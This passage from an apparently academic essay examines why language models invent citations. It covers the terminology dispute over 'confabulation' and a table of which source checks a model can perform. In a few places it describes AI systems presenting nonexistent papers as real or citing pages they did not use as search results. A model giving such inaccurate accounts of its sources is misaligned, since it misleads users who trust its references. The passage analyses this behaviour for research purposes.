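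Following the role-play account, researchers could ask one model for the same references, first as an eager assistant and then as a cautious librarian. If the references it leaves out as the librarian are mostly invented, the model had the knowledge needed for monitoring in both roles but failed to use it as the eager assistant.

### The dispute over "confabulation"

Many writers now prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination". Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, give three reasons: the word doesn't imply that models have sensory experiences, a point they take from Smith and colleagues (2023); it carries less stigma and implies no malice; and healthy people confabulate too. Hicks, Humphries and Slater reject both terms because they suggest that something goes wrong only when the output is false.

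Calling an invented citation a confabulation tends to decide the diagnosis in advance. Smith and colleagues, as quoted by Sui and colleagues, define confabulation as the production of incorrect narrative details that are "not recognized as such" and are mistaken reconstructions of information. Under this definition, the term implies that recall produced a faulty reconstruction and that monitoring missed it. Both may be true, but the experiments have to establish them.

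Sui and colleagues themselves define confabulation differently, as an impulse to turn the available information into a coherent story, and they think it has some value. They scored responses from three collections of dialogues with a classifier trained to recognize stories. Responses labeled as hallucinated scored higher on average than truthful ones, with 0.62 compared with 0.52 in one collection but only 0.655 compared with 0.638 in another. People wrote some of the responses in the first collection, so the pattern isn't specific to models. A reference list hardly tells a story, so this definition does little to explain why a model invents volume numbers.

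The clinical meaning also fits poorly, since a model that invents a paper hasn't misremembered an event. "Invented citation" describes the output without implying a cause.

### Which checks need a record of origin

Whether the two-level account fits depends largely on what the model is supposed to check. The table lists five questions someone might want it to answer about a reference.

| Question | What answering it requires | Available to a model without search? |
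|---|---|---|
| Can I name a paper on this topic? | A signal from the attempt to recall one | Yes, though familiar names can mislead it |
| Does this work exist? | Stored facts about publications | Partly, and less for obscure works |
| Does the work support this claim? | A stored link between the title and its contents | Sometimes |
| Did the user supply this reference, or did I write it? | A record of the conversation | Yes, while the text stays in the context window |
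| Which document taught me this? | A stored link from the fact to its training document | Rarely, without special training |

The first two questions are about knowledge, so the two-level account applies to them even in a system without episodic memory. They also matter most for invented citations. A model that presents a nonexistent paper as real has failed to judge whether the paper exists, and people can make that judgment without remembering what they read.

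The last two questions concern source monitoring. The objection is largely right about the last one for ordinary models. If someone asks a chatbot where it learned a fact and it names a paper, the paper may be the right one, but the chatbot is inferring the origin from what it knows about the subject. Calling a wrong answer a failure to remember the source would be misleading, since training normally stores no memory of the source.

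A system with search has a record of where its retrieved information came from, because the documents it fetches enter its context window along with their addresses. If it then cites a page it didn't use, or presents an address written from its weights as a search result, it didn't act on that record. This can reasonably be called failed source monitoring, even though the system has no episodic memory in Tulving's sense.
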